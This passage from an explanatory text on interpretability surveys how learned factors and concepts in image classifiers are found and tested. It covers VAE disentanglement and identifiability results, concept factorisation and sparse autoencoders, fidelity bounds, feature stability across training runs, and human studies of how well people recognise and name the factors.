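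The limit on precision roughly fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$, so the loss is lowest for the axes that minimize $\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|$. For these axes, the two pixel changes are at right angles to each other. This is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most.

The table applies the formula to the clothes, with $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 1$. The squared effects of sleeve length and width are $\|J_1\|^2$ and $\|J_2\|^2$, and the overlap is the inner product of the two pixel changes.

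| Squared effects on the pixels | Overlap | Error with sleeve length and width as axes | Error with the 45° mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 4 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

In the first row, training the VAE favors the axes that people would name. In the second, it favors no particular axes, so the ones learned are due to chance. In the third, longer sleeves and a wider body darken some of the same pixels, and training favors mixtures of the two. Which axes are favored depends on how the pixels change, which may or may not match the words people use for clothes.

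Rolínek and colleagues checked the explanation by letting the encoder express correlations. On dSprites, a set of artificial pictures of simple shapes, this lowered a disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On Fashion-MNIST, the source of the clothing pictures, they measured how far the decoder's pixel changes were from being perpendicular, where 0 means perfect alignment. An ordinary VAE scored 1.36, the version with correlations 2.02 and a random decoder 2.11. The ordinary encoder therefore pushes the factors towards particular axes, but on the clothing pictures it leaves them far from perfect alignment.

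If the axes depend on pixels, changing the pixels slightly should change the learned factors. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) trained a network to add faint patterns to the images in Shapes3D, which show a geometric shape in a room and vary in six known factors. The patterns gave an entangled code a lower training loss but left the six known factors intact.

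They scored the results with the mutual information gap. For each true factor, this takes the information about it in the most informative latent factor, subtracts that in the second most informative, and divides by the true factor's entropy. The score is the average over all true factors. The 45-degree mixtures of sleeve length and width would score 0, since both are equally informative. The score of a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the penalty, fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same maximum size did not lower the score, which was 0.66.

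This is a worst case, because the network designed the patterns to cause entanglement. But it shows that good scores on such datasets depend on a convenient match between pixels and named factors. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real photographs have the same structure.

### The impossibility result

Rotation works because the prior is round, so a different prior might seem to solve the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that it doesn't, as long as the prior draws the factors independently. For any such prior with a density and at least two factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which

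$$f(z) \text{ has the same distribution as } z, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \text{ for all } i, j$$

almost everywhere. Every new factor then depends on every old one, yet a decoder that first undoes $f$ produces exactly the same distribution of pictures. No method that sees only pictures can tell which set of factors is the true one.

Such a function exists for independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. It converts each factor to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the result, and converts back. For example, the code $(0.8, 0.3)$ becomes $(0.84, -0.52)$, then $(0.97, 0.22)$ after a 45-degree rotation, and finally $(0.83, 0.59)$. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, but each mixes both old ones.

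The theorem covers only priors with independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors, and the later *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats this expectation without proof.

An explainer uses the classifier's output as well as the pictures. The output helps to separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$, but the joint objective still doesn't determine the individual factors within the causal group $\alpha$, because applying $f$ to $\alpha$ alone changes neither the pictures' distribution nor $I(\alpha; Y)$.

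This does not rule out success in practice, because real data and networks have structure that the theorem ignores. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven datasets with known factors. They tried six regularisation strengths for each method and repeated each one with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. The method and the regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Someone who trained the same explainer twice could thus get sleeve length the first time and a mixture the second. (Sparse autoencoders, which split a classifier's own activations into many rarely active features, have a similar instability.)

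One remedy is to train many models and keep the best, which requires a way to recognise the best without labels. Reconstruction error, the VAE bound and similar measures showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen for good scores with one seed did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric, and 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. The 2020 explainer's procedure for choosing the numbers of factors and $\lambda$ also cannot detect disentanglement, because its two criteria are the terms that a rotation leaves unchanged.

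Locatello and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation usually made the sampled codes less correlated but the encoder's means more correlated. Factor sweeps start from these means, so two factor values taken from one picture may not be independent facts about it, even when the prior treats the factors as independent.

Comparing sweeps from several seeds is an easy check. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because every seed may find the same mixture if a mixture fits the pixels best, as in the third row of the clothing table.

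### Labels that settle the factors

The impossibility result no longer applies if additional observed data can distinguish the true factors from their mixtures. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues used an additional variable, such as the time of each observation. In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (2022), Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues used only the class labels that the classifier needs anyway. Their method, CLAP, trains a VAE together with a simple predictor, so its explanations are not post-hoc.

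CLAP assumes that the class $Y$ influences a set of core factors $Z_c$, which combine with style factors $Z_s$ to produce the picture. Within a class, the core factors are independent of each other and normally distributed, with means and variances that may differ between classes. The style factors are unrelated to the class.

Suppose sleeve length and width each have variance 1 among T-shirts, and variances 4 and 2 among coats. The covariance of the two 45-degree mixtures within a class is

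$$\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha'_1, \alpha'_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(\text{sleeve length}) - \mathrm{Var}(\text{width})\big).$$

It is 0 for T-shirts and 1 for coats. The mixtures are therefore correlated among coats, which violates the model's assumptions, so only the original factors fit both classes. If both variances were 4 among coats, the mixtures would fit too. Different means wouldn't rule out the mixtures, because their means can also differ between classes.

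The theorem therefore requires every core factor's variance to differ between two classes, each by a different ratio. A weaker version allows different pairs of classes for different factors. CLAP then recovers the true core factors, up to order and scale, given unlimited data, no noise, enough latent factors, and a simple predictor that can reach the best possible accuracy. Taeb and colleagues extend the result to noisy data.

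The method trains two encoders with one shared decoder. One encoder takes the picture and its class label, which makes the core factors identifiable. The other takes only the picture and feeds the simple predictor, so the predictor can classify new pictures. A penalty removes unnecessary latent factors.

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on three standard datasets, including Shapes3D, with yes-or-no labels they generated from some of the known factors. Accuracy exceeded 99% on each dataset, and sweeping each core factor appeared to change one true factor, such as size or colour. When they trained only the encoder and predictor that don't take the label as an input, the features still predicted the labels fully, but sweeping one feature changed several true factors at once, as expected from the rotation argument. The factors were also less well separated when there was only one label to learn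 from.

The medical test used chest X-rays with 14 disease labels each. CLAP reached an accuracy of 0.903, compared with 0.898 for CCVAE, an earlier VAE that also predicts labels. Viewers could name CLAP's sweeps "heart shape" and "lung shape", whereas CCVAE's sweeps changed heart and lung features together. Lung shape had more weight for lung infiltration, in which dense substances collect in the lungs, than for atelectasis.

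This is promising but doesn't test the theorem, because nobody knows the true factors of an X-ray. The assumption that the factors are independent within a disease is also doubtful, since a patient's build probably affects both heart and lungs. The accuracies are hard to interpret on their own, because if most of the diseases are rare in the data, always predicting "absent" would score well too.

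The theorem would often fail if one made CLAP post-hoc by replacing the true labels with a black box's outputs. For example, if a classifier outputs "coat" when sleeve length plus width exceeds a threshold, then the items it calls coats must be wide if they have short sleeves. This makes sleeve length and width dependent within the class, like the two qualities of the sold paintings in the auction example. An output that depends on a single factor doesn't cause this problem.

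A theorem about the best possible solution also doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Slow-VAE learns from changes over time and has an identifiability proof, yet its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on Zietlow and colleagues' altered pictures. The score of another method that uses time but isn't a VAE rose from 0.44 to 0.47. Slow-VAE evidently still has the usual bias toward axes that suit the pixels, despite its proof.

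### Conditions for finding concepts after training

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) prove that post-hoc methods can ensure that learned concepts match the true ones under certain conditions. Taeb and colleagues write that post-hoc methods can't ensure this. Leemann and colleagues start from an existing encoder whose output $e$ is a linear mixture of the true factors $z$, $e = Dz$. They look for a matrix $M$ that undoes the mixing, so that each entry of $Me$ equals one true factor up to scale.

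| Method | What the true factors must satisfy |
|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances, and encoded at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one following a bell curve |
| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | Each factor changes different pixels in any given picture |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | The pixel changes are at right angles, and their relative sizes vary between pictures |

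ICA looks for statistically independent directions. It can't single out any particular set if the codes follow a VAE's usual prior, a standard normal distribution, because the coordinates stay independent under every rotation.

Leemann and colleagues' two methods, DMA and IMA, don't need the factors to be independent. For each encoder output, DMA computes a saliency map showing which pixels affect it, then recombines the outputs until their maps no longer overlap. This suits factors such as a bird's wings and head, but not the colour and width of a single bar, which share pixels. On a toy dataset of such bars, only IMA recovered the factors.

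IMA's condition on relative sizes excludes ties like the one in the second row of the clothing table. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky". If both halves always affect the picture equally, "upper sky" and "lower sky" fit the data just as well.

Both methods also require a "faithful" encoder, whose output must contain the true factors in linear form and must not respond to pixel changes that those factors can't produce. Real encoders meet these conditions only approximately, so the experiments matter more than the proofs.

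Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on Shapes3D with two of the six factors correlated, using four kinds of VAE and three pairs of factors. Their score is 1 if each concept predicts exactly one true factor and vice versa. By their count, DMA or IMA beat the VAE's own axes, PCA and ICA in 11 of the 12 cases. For a β-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, DMA raised the score from 0.50 to 0.64. In the worst case, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56, and someone without the true factors couldn't tell whether DMA had helped or hurt.

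The best method also depends on the data. For the features of a small classifier, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the true factors were uncorrelated. When two of the factors were strongly correlated, ICA scored 0.31 and DMA 0.39. Leemann and colleagues recommend ICA when there is evidence that the factors are independent, but such evidence is hard to collect for factors that nobody has identified yet.

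The researchers also extracted 30 concepts from a network that recognises bird species. The first concept ordered the birds from black to white and closely followed the human annotation "primary color: white". The method found this concept without labels, but the researchers used the human annotations to show what it meant.

### Matching a factor to a person's concept

An identifiability theorem guarantees that a method will find the same factors again. For an explanation, a factor should also match one of the viewer's concepts, and the viewer should name it correctly. The theorem doesn't ensure this, since a model with the guarantee may recover a scanner setting for which a doctor has no concept. With a lucky random seed, a clean sleeve-length factor may also appear in a model that has no guarantee. Taeb and colleagues limit their claim of interpretability to cases where an expert can interpret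 the true factors.

People can misname a factor even when it tracks something familiar. Suppose the "lung shape" factor in the X-rays really tracks how deeply the patient breathed in. The sweep would show lungs changing shape, so the name would seem obvious. A doctor who trusted the name might look for disease when the model had picked up a shallow breath from a patient too weak to take a deep one.

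Marconato and colleagues call the match between a model's factors and a person's concepts alignment, and describe it in terms of whether the person can transfer her names to the factors. They distinguish it from disentanglement, which they define by interventions. A learned factor $M_j$ passes if there is a true factor $G_i$ such that, for every value $g_i$ and all values $g_{-i}$ of the other true factors,

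$$p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i)\big) = p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i,\ G_{-i} = g_{-i})\big).$$

When $G_i$ is fixed, changing the other true factors must not affect $M_j$. The mixture $(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/\sqrt 2$ fails this requirement because, with sleeve length fixed at 1, changing width from −1 to 1 changes the mixture from 0 to 1.41.

Alignment is stricter than the test above. A learned factor could pass that test by depending only on sleeve length, yet have a low value for T-shirts and equally high values for sleeveless tops and long-sleeved coats. A viewer who named this factor "sleeve length" would misread its values.

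Concepts also differ between people. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", a word that may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. People's concepts needn't be separable, either. Many people's idea of an older face includes grey hair, so an entangled age factor may match it better than a disentangled one. Marconato and colleagues therefore include cases where human concepts influence one another.

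Labels are the most direct way to give a factor a human meaning, and they can specify sleeve length rather than one of its mixtures. They don't guarantee alignment, though, because a concept score can contain information about other concepts, which is called leakage. Suppose a model gives "striped" a score of 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for striped shirts. Both scores are correct at a threshold of 0.5, so the concept's accuracy is perfect, but a later layer can use the score to distinguish zebras from shirts. Marconato and colleagues show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, which accuracy alone can miss.

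Labels also limit an explanation to concepts someone thought to label, whereas learned factors can reveal unexpected ones, as the dials for drawn lesions revealed the surgical markings. But one learned factor may combine the markings with the lesion's size, and a viewer may then notice only the size.

A reasonable compromise is to learn the causal group without labels, then use a few labels to choose its axes. Two causal factors require choosing one angle, and $K$ factors require choosing $K(K-1)/2$. With sleeve length measured in a few hundred pictures, one can find the direction in $\alpha$ that best predicts it and align the first axis with that direction. A poor prediction would suggest that sleeve length isn't among the aspects in the causal group. Rotating the axes can't undo more complicated mixtures of factors. If long-sleeved garments in the sample also tend to be dark, the direction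 will partly track darkness, so a sweep is still needed to check the rotated factor.

With two causal factors, one can also arrange the decoded pictures on a plane, as in SurroCBM, and colour their borders by predicted class, instead of showing two separate sweeps. Rotating the factors turns this plane but doesn't change which garments lie next to each other or where the class boundaries run between them, so there is no need to choose a pair of axes. The viewer can then see that the classifier separates T-shirts from coats along a particular diagonal, even if that diagonal has no name.

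## Concepts found in the classifier's own activations

A trained classifier already turns every picture into a list of numbers, its internal activations. One can search these activations for concepts instead of learning a new code for the pictures. Concept activation vectors are also found in the activations, but finding them requires labelled examples, which this search does not need. The aim is to find a few directions that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce the activations of many pictures.

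### ICE, step by step

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, call their method ICE. It suits networks such as ResNet-50, whose last feature map divides the picture into 7 by 7 locations and gives each location 2,048 non-negative activations, one per channel. The network averages each channel over the locations, multiplies the averages by the class weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$ to get the class score. To explain one class, ICE proceeds as follows:

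1. Run pictures of that class through the network and stack the activations of all their locations into a matrix $V$, with one row per location.
2. Choose a number of concepts, such as 10, and find non-negative matrices $S$ and $P$ that make the squared error of $V \approx SP$ as small as possible. Each row $p_i$ of $P$ is a direction in activation space, and $S$ holds the amount of each direction at each location.
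3. Compute the weight of each concept in the class score, $p_i \cdot w$.
4. For a new picture, keep $P$ fixed, fit non-negative coefficients at every location and average them over the locations. With $\bar s_i$ for the average coefficient of concept $i$ and $\bar u$ for the average of whatever the fit leaves over, the score is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \bar s_i\,(p_i \cdot w) + \bar u \cdot w.$$

5. Show each concept through the training pictures with the highest average coefficients, highlighting the areas where the coefficient is in the upper half of its range.

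For example, a network might have three channels and two locations, with weights $w = (2, -1, 1)$ and constant $b = -1$ for the class "zebra". ICE might find the directions $p_1 = (1, 0, 1)$, which highlights striped patches, and $p_2 = (0, 2, 1)$, which highlights grass. Their weights for "zebra" are then 3 and −1. One zebra picture has activations $(3.8, 0.4, 2.2)$ at the first location and $(1, 2, 2)$ at the second. The best fit uses 3 units of stripes and no grass at the first location, and 1 unit of each at the second, so the average coefficients are 2 and 0.5. Stripes contribute 6, grass −0.5 and the constant −1, for an estimated score of 4.5. The network's actual score is 4.7. The difference of 0.2 comes from the part of the first location's activations that the two directions can't reproduce.

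A concept's weight is the same for every picture because only averaging and a linear step follow the last feature map. This makes a TCAV score uninformative, since it uses only the sign of the derivative, but ICE also uses the size. At earlier layers the derivative varies between pictures and ICE would have to average it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the last feature map.

Intervening on the reconstructed activations to remove the stripes concept would lower the score by exactly 6. Painting over the stripes in the picture might change the score by a different amount, because there may be no picture of a zebra without stripes that produces the remaining activations.

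Zhang and colleagues also tried PCA, which allows negative values, and k-means clustering. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, with non-negative factorisation close behind and clustering last. With at least 30 concepts per class, classifying from the reconstructed activations cost 2–5% accuracy for the first two. But when people had to match a highlighted patch to one of five concepts from ResNet-50, they were right 74% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66% with clusters and only 38% with PCA. The most faithful directions were the hardest to recognise. (The advantage over clusters was statistically significant in only one of three settings.)

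### ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat several methods as minimising the same objective, $\|V - SP\|^2$, with different restrictions on $S$ and $P$. They list ICE under PCA, although the ICE paper favours non-negative factorisation.

| Method | What it factorises | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Activations of image segments | Each segment belongs to exactly one concept |
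| ICE | Every location of the last feature map | All coefficients and directions are non-negative |
| CRAFT | Activations at a chosen layer | The same as for ICE |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a whole dataset | A small network computes the coefficients, and most are zero |

ACE came before ICE. It cuts pictures of a class into segments and clusters the segments' activations, and each cluster becomes a concept. In the zebra example, the second location is part stripes and part grass, but a clustering method has to assign it to one or the other. ACE also discards some segments as irrelevant, which makes it hard to reconstruct a prediction from the concepts and measure how much the explanation has lost.

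CRAFT uses the same factorisation as ICE. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, CRAFT gives each concept a single coefficient instead of the map of coefficients used in ICE, and the rest of the network may be non-linear. If it is, the output is no longer a simple sum of weights times coefficients.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the fitting in step 4 with a formula. For an activation vector $a$, the coefficient of concept $i$ is

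$$s_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot a + \beta_i),$$

where training sets $e_i$ and $\beta_i$ along with the directions. A penalty keeps most coefficients at zero, or a TopK rule keeps only the $K$ largest. Because training works on small batches, it can handle far more data than the older methods. Fel and colleagues used over 250 million activation vectors per pass through ImageNet, and usually five times as many directions as channels. The user then gets thousands of features for all classes together instead of ten for one class, and still has to find out which of them matter for a given decision.

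### What good reconstruction guarantees

All four methods contain an encoder $E$ from activations to coefficients and a decoder $D$ back to activations, which Kůr and colleagues call a concept autoencoder. The decoder's output is not a picture. Write the classifier as $f(x) = r(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part up to the chosen layer and $r$ is the rest. Sending the reconstructed activations through the rest gives a second classifier, $f_A(x) = r(D(E(\phi(x))))$. Three errors, each a root mean square over pictures, describe what gets lost:

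- The reconstruction error (RE) compares the activations with their reconstructions.
- The fidelity error (FE) compares $f(x)$ with $f_A(x)$.
- The completeness error (CE) is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting $f(x)$ from the coefficients alone.

Kůr and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{CE} \;\leq\; \mathrm{FE} \;\leq\; L \cdot \mathrm{RE}.$$

The first inequality holds because $f_A$ is one way of predicting the output from the coefficients, so the best way can't be worse than $f_A$. In the second, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $r$, the largest factor by which $r$ can enlarge a difference between two sets of activations.

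To put numbers on this, add a second zebra picture with activations $(3, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$. Its coefficients are the same as the first picture's, but the two directions reproduce it exactly, and its score is 4.5. The reconstructed classifier gives both pictures 4.5. Its errors are 0.2 and 0, so FE is 0.14. No function of the coefficients can tell the pictures apart, and the best it can do is to answer 4.6 for both, so CE is 0.10. The lengths of the reconstruction errors are 1.2 and 0, which makes RE 0.85. For two locations $L$ is $\|w\|/\sqrt{2} = 1.73$, and the chain reads

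$$0.10 \;\leq\; 0.14 \;\leq\; 1.47.$$

The second bound is ten times too high here and about as loose in practice. On ResNet-50 with 5 to 50 concepts, Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error was about a tenth of the bound at the last feature map and a quarter of it just before the final layer. Most reconstruction errors point in directions that hardly affect the scores, and errors at different locations partly cancel. The first inequality was much tighter, since the best functions they could fit to the coefficients reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%.

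They also compare three ways of measuring a concept's contribution: adding it alone, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its coefficient by the gradient. If $D$ and $r$ are linear up to a constant, all three agree, and the contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed score. This condition holds for ICE's class scores but not for the probabilities computed from them.

A set of concepts can look nearly complete and still explain nothing. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that computes the exclusive or of several independent coin tosses, with each toss as a concept. If there are ten tosses, the completeness score is 1 with all ten and 0 with only nine, because the tenth can always reverse the answer. A reconstruction that preserves nine tenths of the activations is therefore reassuring only if $L$ is small enough to limit how much the missing tenth can change the output.

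Kůr and colleagues apply their theorem to activations, but the proof also works if the picture itself is treated as the activations. Then $\phi$ does nothing and $r$ is the whole classifier, so an explainer with a pixel-space decoder, like the one O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained, has the same kind of guarantee, but with the Lipschitz constant of the entire network. That constant is likely to be huge, because tiny changes to the pixels can flip the output of many classifiers. Suppose a change of length 0.5 can move a score by 20, so that $L$ is at least 40. If a reconstruction of a 28 by 28 picture is off by 0.1 at every pixel, its error has length 2.8, and the bound on the error in the score is at least 112.

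An explainer with a weak guarantee may still have a small fidelity error, but someone has to measure that error or train the explainer to reduce it, as StylEx does. The stronger guarantee for activations doesn't cover what the concepts mean.

### Patches compared with sweeps

ICE needs access to the network's inner layers, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method needs only class probabilities and input gradients. This difference may determine which method to choose for anyone who has to explain somebody else's classifier.

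If the classifier's activations are available, factorising them has an advantage because no model has to reconstruct the image. Factorisation can find a direction for logos in a clothing classifier's activations even if a VAE never learns to draw logos, as long as some of the images contain them.

As with a saliency map, the weakness of highlighted patches is that the viewer has to guess which property of the patch is meant. If a direction highlights the red breasts of several birds, it could stand for the colour, the texture of the feathers or the shape of the breast. A sweep from a disentangled code would let the viewer tell these apart.

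### Decoding activation features into pictures

Recent work tries to get both advantages by finding a feature in the activations and using a generative model to show what changing it does. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do this for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two image encoders that represent a picture as a grid of patches. They train a sparse autoencoder on the patch activations. To change feature $k$, they multiply its coefficient $s_k$ by $\gamma$ and move the patch's activations from $a$ to

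$$a' = a + (\gamma - 1)\, s_k\, p_k.$$

The method scales a feature by $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0$ removes it and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. It adds only the resulting change to the original activations, which keeps the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the result. It edits only the patches where the feature is strongest (the smallest set with 80% of its total activation, and at least four patches), then runs the encoder's last layer and decodes the output with a separately trained image decoder. In one example, two features respond to nearly the same pictures and regions, but the decoded pictures show that one controls whether a pattern is present and the other controls how dense it is.

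Predictions usually depend on a summary token that collects information from all the patches, and the image decoder can't take this token as input. Gu and colleagues therefore use gradients to find the patch features that most influence a given feature of the summary token, and change those patch features together.

To test whether the decoded pictures help, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new pictures activates the feature more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3. Guessing would give 50%.

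| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High activation and decoded changes | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The decoded changes add one or two points for birds and cars and make the answers worse for ImageNet. Ordinary pictures with low activation add about six points for birds and cars and need no decoder. The gain from the decoded changes is rather modest, but the test may underestimate the method because it covers when a feature is active, while the decoded pictures show what happens when the feature changes. The judge is a language model, and people may use such pictures differently.

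The image decoder has the same problems as factor sweeps, especially because Gu and colleagues allow negative $\gamma$, which pushes a coefficient to values the sparse autoencoder never produces. In related work, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to steer the images a diffusion model generates, but that setting has no classifier to explain.

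### Whether the same features come back

The zebra example also shows that a good reconstruction doesn't determine the concept directions. We can replace $p_2$ with $p_1 + p_2 = (1, 2, 2)$, which stands for stripes and grass together. The first location is then 3 units of $p_1$ and the second is 1 unit of the new direction, so the coefficients are still non-negative and the reconstruction is the same. But the second concept now has a weight of 2 instead of −1, so it raises the zebra score by 1, whereas grass lowered it by 0.5. A patch of pure grass would rule out the new pair, because reconstructing it would take a negative amount of $p_1$. Without such a patch, the choice between the pairs is arbitrary, as with the rotated factors of a VAE.

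The same difficulty arises with sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of them on language models, changing only the random seed. They matched features between the two runs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

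Many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the second run had no real counterpart to it. So a convincing-sounding explanation of a feature is not evidence that another run would produce the same feature.

The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient. A direction halfway between two perpendicular ones has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so an equal mixture of sleeve length and width would count as a match for sleeve length.

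Fel and colleagues found similar instability in image models. They measured the average cosine between matched directions across four runs that differed only in the random seed. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

| Method | Variance of the activations explained | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder with TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
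| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

They take an average near 0.5 to mean that about half of the concepts survive a new run, but it could equally mean that every concept comes back somewhat changed.

Their remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, builds every direction as a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres that represent real activations. The relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. The constraint prevents directions that point away from all the data and barely reduces reconstruction accuracy. However, some of the agreement between runs may come from a common starting point. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a fixed cluster centre, so if the runs also share their centres, the seed changes little between runs.

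Runs could also agree on the wrong concepts, so Fel and colleagues tested separately whether the concepts were right, using collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. The relaxed version detected which objects were present with 94% accuracy on DINOv2 activations, compared with 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so TopK's 81% looks poor and the improvement looks substantial.

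More training data also helps features recur, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much data is enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared small training runs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with a run on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, a TopK-type autoencoder shared 2.2% of its features with the large run after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. Yet after 5 million tokens its reconstructions were already close to those of the large run. Kůr and colleagues' bound would therefore have been nearly as good for the 5-million-token run, even though almost none of its features recurred in the large one.

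In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose and compared only the decoder directions, so their higher figure doesn't contradict the earlier result. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features were active less often, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction less than deleting stable ones, even when deleting four times as many.

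Together, the unstable features spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. For a classifier with a linear last step, this suggests adding the contributions of all features in such a region and reporting one number for the group. In the zebra example, stripes and grass contribute 6 and −0.5, while the alternative pair contributes 4.5 and 1, so both pairs add up to 5.5.

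## Whether people understand the learned factors

A factor that reappears in every training run is still useless to someone who can't tell what it changes. Suppose an explainer for a clothing classifier has a factor for sleeve length. Viewers should agree that it changes the sleeves and not the garment's width or colour. They should be able to use it to predict how the classifier will label a new coat. If the classifier responds to a logo, they should be able to notice this from the decoded pictures.

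### What a disentanglement score leaves out

Scores such as the mutual information gap compare the latent factors with known true factors, which mostly limits them to artificial data. They involve neither a viewer nor a classifier, so a perfect score doesn't mean that people can understand the factors or that the factors explain the classifier's decisions.

People can fail to recognize a factor even when a model is perfectly disentangled. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, built such a model, a decoder whose inputs are the true factors of dSprites. They showed people pictures with low, medium and high values of one factor and asked which group a new picture belonged to. For rotation, people did little better than guessing. Low values are close to 0 degrees and high values are close to 360, so the two groups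 look nearly the same.

A trained network can't replace human viewers either. Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored their factors by how well a network recognised which factor had been used to edit an image, and they write that studies with people would strengthen the case that the factors show meaningful attributes. The score means little by itself. In one of their tuning runs on portraits, which put too much weight on the disentangler, the network still recognised 97% of the edits, but the classifier's output barely followed the requested probability (a correlation of 0.04), and another network could tell the edited portraits from real ones 98% of the time.

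### Recognising and naming an attribute

*Explaining in Style* tested StylEx's attributes on people in two ways. In the recognition test, each person saw four short animations, each showing one attribute changing in a picture. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and the person had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The test compared the top six attributes from StylEx with the top six from a baseline, which selected the coordinates of a standard StyleGAN2 that differ most between the labelled classes.

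| Classifier | Coordinates that differ between classes | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, as perceived | 78% | 96% |
| Age, as perceived | 85% | 98% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 91% | 92% |
| Cats and dogs | 65% | 93% |

People may get these high scores by matching animations without understanding them. Ross and colleagues found this with their low, medium and high groups. On a dataset of curves, each a straight line plus a sine wave, people were right 81% of the time with the factors of a plain autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Students who talked through the task said they matched pictures by eye. This was sometimes easy with the autoencoder because the pictures within a group looked so alike.

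The layout of the pictures also matters. When Ross and colleagues arranged dSprites pictures in rows, as in a factor sweep, people had trouble with the factor that moves the shape sideways but almost none with the one that moves it up and down. Sideways movement runs along the row, so it is hard to distinguish from the spacing of the pictures. An animation avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it to a printed row.

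In the naming test, a different group of people watched four animations of one attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute. All but one of StylEx's attributes had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the other method's attributes.

This is much better evidence of agreement, but participants had to name only the most prominent change. If an attribute adds glasses and also greys the hair slightly, everyone will write "glasses", and the classifier may be responding to the hair. The test also covered only faces, cats and dogs, because lay people know these well and are likely to choose similar words. It left out the retinas, where a method that needs no labels would be most useful.

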